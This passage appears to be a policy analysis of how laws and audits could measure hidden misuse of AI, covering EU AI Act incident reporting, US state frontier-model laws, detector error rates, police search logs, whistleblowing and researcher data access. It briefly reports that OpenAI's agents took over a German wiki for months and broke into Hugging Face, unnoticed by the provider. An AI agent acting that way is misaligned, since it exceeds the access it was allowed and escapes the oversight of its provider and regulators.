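Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes programs for identifying people by their faces, to report any *serious incident* to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

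A police officer who looks up a former partner's face may well breach those fundamental-rights laws. It is less clear that the search would count as an "incident", because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined. The bigger obstacle is that the deadline starts only when somebody notices. The company that supplied the software must report, but the people best placed to recognise an improper search work for the police, so the company may have nothing to report if they never read the log.

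Article 73 may have little practical effect yet. It began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had just postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for face recognition and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, nevertheless treats the reporting duty as already in force for some products. If a police system is on the market before the rules start and its design doesn't change significantly, its provider and users have until August 2030 to comply.

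Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Misuse by a customer can qualify if it leads to such harm and the provider finds out, but a conversation in which somebody plans a poisoning and then gives up would not.

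The first disputes under Article 55 are about AI agents that acted on their own, which isn't misuse, but they show how heavily the reporting duty relies on the provider. The Next Web describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. If a provider can miss its own agents' activity on a website, it can also miss a customer who misuses a model by asking careful questions in private.

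Experts disagree about what companies must report. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the definition of a reportable incident arguably didn't cover it, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. In another case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI filed no formal report, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

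Neither article requires anyone to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the lack of a duty to combine them, although national authorities must notify the Commission of the incidents reported to them under Article 73.

The EU has dealt with one kind of private misuse more directly. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems made to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The ban also covers other systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. It applies to making an image, even if nobody shares it. The regulation suggests abuse detection as one safeguard, so more providers may start looking for such requests, but they don't have to publish how many they find.

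### State laws in the US

Fischer and Presta find no American federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break into other systems. State laws impose some reporting duties, but only on developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

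Apart from security breaches and loss of control over a model, the main trigger for reporting is harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The shooter in Tumbler Ridge, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned months earlier, killed eight people. An attack like that would fall far below the threshold even if a chatbot had helped to plan it, as would stalking, blackmail or making fake nudes.

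Members of the public can also submit reports in California. According to CounselStack, which hosts the text of the law, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that companies' trade secrets may be blacked out even in the copies legislators receive. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the state must begin publishing anonymised annual reports by 1 January 2027. These could show how many catastrophes or near-catastrophes companies have reported, but not how often people misuse AI.

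New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta say both use essentially California's definition of an incident. Illinois also requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices, which could be more useful for exposing hidden misuse. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in the country.

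| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Does private misuse by a user qualify? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, critical disruption or a breach of fundamental rights | Possibly, if somebody notices it | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms | Only after serious harm that the provider can link to its model | No duty to publish reports |
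| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches, loss of control | Only at catastrophic scale | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California | Only at catastrophic scale | No duty to publish reports |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists China as the only country outside Europe and the United States with such a mandate by July 2025.

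### Regular statistics from providers

A provider's threat report covers only the cases it chooses to describe. Regular statistics would cover every kind of misuse on a fixed schedule, including kinds the provider would rather not discuss. For each kind, a provider could publish how many accounts it acted against, how it found them and how many people used the service. This would help most with attack planning and private sexual images, where the provider may be the only one besides the users with a record. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect such usage data alongside data on incidents and their effects, which would supply the missing exposure figures.

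The figures would be useless without a common definition. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and found only six data fields in common. Of six AIAAIC entries they examined, three might not count as incidents under other definitions. One was about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. If two providers differed as much as these databases do, one might count every refused request for a fake nude and the other only the images it produced.

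A standard form can still produce misleading totals, as the CyberTipline's did with its single checkbox for "Generative AI". A misuse form would need separate boxes for what the user asked, what the model produced and what the user is known to have done with it.

Publishing misuse figures also gives companies a reason to search less. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 customers who misuse their models. One searches hard and finds 900, while the other finds 100. The first company looks nine times worse in the published figures, and its managers may question spending money on the search.

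Independent auditors could correct for this with test accounts. If an auditor made harmful requests from 100 accounts at each company, the first company might catch 90 and the second 10, giving estimated capture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing each company's real findings by its capture probability gives 900 / 0.9 and 100 / 0.1, or about 1,000 offenders at both. These estimates would be too low if real offenders hide better than auditors do, which seems likely, but comparing them would still be fairer than comparing raw counts.

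### False alarms and private conversations

Most statistics on misuse would begin with software that flags suspicious users, and its errors matter a great deal when misuse is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users misuses a system, and a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The share of its flags that are correct is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. Among a million users, there are 100 offenders, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 innocent people. On a service with 800 million users, it would flag about eight million innocent people.

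A second check by human reviewers helps. If they were as accurate as the software and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, about half of the users they confirmed would be real offenders. But the reviewers judge the same text as the software, so both may well wrongly flag a crime novelist.

These errors do much more damage if the aim is to report individuals to the police than if it is to count offenders. Reviewers can estimate the total by checking a random 500 of the 10,098 flagged users, without accusing any of the other 9,598. If they find five offenders, the estimate for all flagged users is about 100, with a 95% range of roughly 30 to 230.

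The estimate still leaves out offenders whom the software missed. Suppose reviewers also check 10,000 of the 989,902 unflagged users and find no offenders. By the rule of three, almost 300 of the unflagged users could still be offenders. Narrowing that range means reading the messages of many more people whom nobody has reason to suspect.

Searching every conversation for wrongdoing is itself a form of surveillance. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and legal troubles, and the same system can search for those too. A government that obtained it to find people planning attacks could order the provider to look for people planning protests. Even before anyone abused the system, it might do harm if people stopped asking for help they needed.

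This is a good argument against making providers scan more conversations or pass every flag to the police. It is a weaker argument against publishing totals from the scans they already run to enforce their own rules, because totals need not identify anyone. Very small totals are riskier, since "one user in Luxembourg" might be recognisable, but a provider can combine countries or withhold those figures.

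Sampling limits the intrusion further. If staff read a random 10,000 conversations out of 100 million, each conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being read. A sample like this can measure fairly common misuse, such as drafting scam messages, but not rarer misuse such as attack planning. An independent auditor could check the provider's classifications without publishing any text. Because the auditor would also be reading private messages, they would need a small sample, strict secrecy and no power to use the material for anything else.

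### Search logs that outsiders check

For police search tools, privacy is a reason to keep logs, because a record of officers' searches protects the people they look up. Compulsory logs would reveal improper searches even when the victim never learned of them, if someone outside the force checked the entries.

In Europe, the AI Act will require part of this once its postponed rules apply. Face-identification systems will have to be able to record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Police forces will also have to send authorities annual reports on their use of face recognition on recorded material. Those reports could supply the denominator that American researchers lacked when they tried to estimate the risk of wrongful arrest.

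But the Act doesn't require logs to include a reason for the search or a case number. It requires the input only when the search produced a match, so an officer who looked up a neighbour and got no result might leave only a time and the name of a database. A useful log would record every search and link it to a case file, and officers wouldn't be able to edit the entry later.

Suppose a police force runs 100,000 searches a year, of which 500 are improper. An auditor who compared 600 random searches with their case files would have a 95% chance of drawing at least one improper search. If the only misuse was one officer's 28 searches, as in Little Rock, the chance would be about 16%. Auditors therefore also need to look for patterns, such as repeated searches for one car by an officer with no open case involving it.

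Checking 600 files takes work, and publishing the full log could expose victims or warn suspects. Giving the auditor the full log but publishing only totals would avoid most of those risks. These measures don't help when the harmful searches are official policy, as in Xinjiang, unless the auditor is also allowed to question the policy.

### Confidential reports and whistleblowers

Aviation has a system for learning about safety problems that people would otherwise keep to themselves. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report them to NASA, which removes names before analysing the reports. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and the agency that does generally waives penalties for people who report their own unintentional violations within ten days. Agarwal and Nene credit the systematic study of aviation incidents with a drastic fall in accidents.

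A reporting system like aviation's could collect many AI product failures and near misses that never reach the news, but it would reveal less about misuse. Aviation's protection for people who report doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations, and misuse is deliberate, so a stalker would get no protection by reporting himself. The useful reports would come from other people who see signs of misuse, such as a bank employee who keeps hearing about cloned voices, a teacher who deals quietly with fake nudes, or a police administrator who notices that nobody reads the search log.

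*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines when different designs are appropriate, since proposals have different and sometimes conflicting goals. For hidden misuse, the conflict is mainly between learning from incidents and punishing institutions. If a report can lead to a fine for the bank or the school, fewer people will send one. Without that risk, institutions that ignored a problem for years may go unpunished. A sensible compromise is to protect the person who reports and leave the institution's existing legal duties in place.

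Confidential reports can reveal new methods and neglected places to look, but a count of them is no better than a count of complaints.

Whistleblowers disclose what an institution wants to hide, so their reports could expose censorship tools, official surveillance and a provider's decision to keep quiet about misuse it has found. The EU AI Office runs an anonymous channel for people professionally connected to AI model providers, according to Pimlico's *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026). They can write in any EU language, upload documents and correspond through a secure inbox. California and Illinois protect whistleblowing employees of frontier developers, and from 2027 California's attorney general must publish annual summaries of whistleblower reports.

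These protections are for people inside AI companies. A police officer who sees a colleague tracking an ex-wife has to rely on ordinary employment law. California's AI law mostly protects warnings about catastrophic risks, not about stalking or fraud. An official in Xinjiang has no protection. Even where the law is strong, an insider may know about one programme and not know whether it is typical. Documents that include a total and a date, as the leaked Xinjiang bulletin did, are far more useful than a general account of wrongdoing.

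### Researcher access to provider logs

Outside researchers could use provider logs to study questions the company hasn't asked or doesn't want to answer. They could apply one definition of misuse to several companies' data, or estimate how many of the scam requests that OpenAI mentions lead to repeated use. They could also look for requests that the provider's filters routinely miss.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent. It lets researchers approved by a regulator request internal data from very large online platforms. The regulator's role matters because a company that decides on requests itself can refuse them, as X did when Fontana and colleagues asked for data. The Act doesn't cover every chatbot or provider, though, and researchers would need similar rights elsewhere.

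Researchers could study conversations without receiving copies by submitting their analysis to a secure system run by the provider or a third party, which would return only totals. To protect individuals, the system could add a small random number to each total. If that number is typically about ten in either direction, a count of 80,000 scam accounts remains accurate, but three users planning attacks might appear as none or as 13. Suppressing small groups, as Anthropic's Clio does, also obscures such small counts. These safeguards make access acceptable but hide the rarest misuse, so a few vetted people would have to see individual cases under much stricter rules to study it.

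Even complete access covers only what the provider stored, and a provider that expects inspections may store less. A law on access would therefore have to set a minimum period for keeping logs, which would increase the privacy risk for everyone whose messages are in them.

### What would stay unseen

The entries below are judgments based on who would hold each record. "Partly" means the method would reveal some cases but could not give a reliable total without other evidence.

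| Misuse | Provider statistics | Audited search logs | Confidential reports | Whistleblowers | Researcher access | What would stay unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published deepfakes and spam | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Which model made much of the material |
| Voice-clone fraud and phishing | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Victims who never realise, and AI that nobody recognises |
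| Sexual images kept private | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Images from apps that keep no records |
| Improper searches by police officers | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Single searches with a plausible reason |
| Surveillance or censorship ordered by an institution | Partly | Only if auditors can question the orders | No | Partly | Partly | Programmes without leaks or outside auditors |
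| Attack planning on a provider's servers | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Requests that look innocent |
| **Private use of an open-weight model on the user's own computer** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **Rarely** | **No** | **Nearly everything, until the product or the computer reaches somebody else** |

The last row could grow because of the others. If monitoring by providers drives offenders to models on their own computers, the published figures will fall while the misuse continues. Suppose a provider detects half of its 1,000 offenders and reports 500. The next year, 600 of them switch to open-weight models, so the provider reports only 200. Reported misuse falls 60%, although the number of offenders hasn't changed.

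Many won't switch, because a commercial chatbot is more convenient and often more capable. The Cambodian scammers even pasted their list of victims into ChatGPT. But those who do switch are likely to be more careful, and the serious cases may be concentrated among them.

Extending reporting laws to the developers of open-weight models would expose little misuse of those models, since the developers have no logs of local use to hand over. Download figures are a poor substitute because one company may download a model once and serve thousands of people, while a hobbyist may download ten models and use none of them.

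Police could collect somewhat better evidence by looking for local AI models on every computer they seize in fraud, abuse and attack investigations, and recording whether the suspect used one in the crime. Published totals would show whether local models were becoming more common among people who get caught, but not how many others use them.
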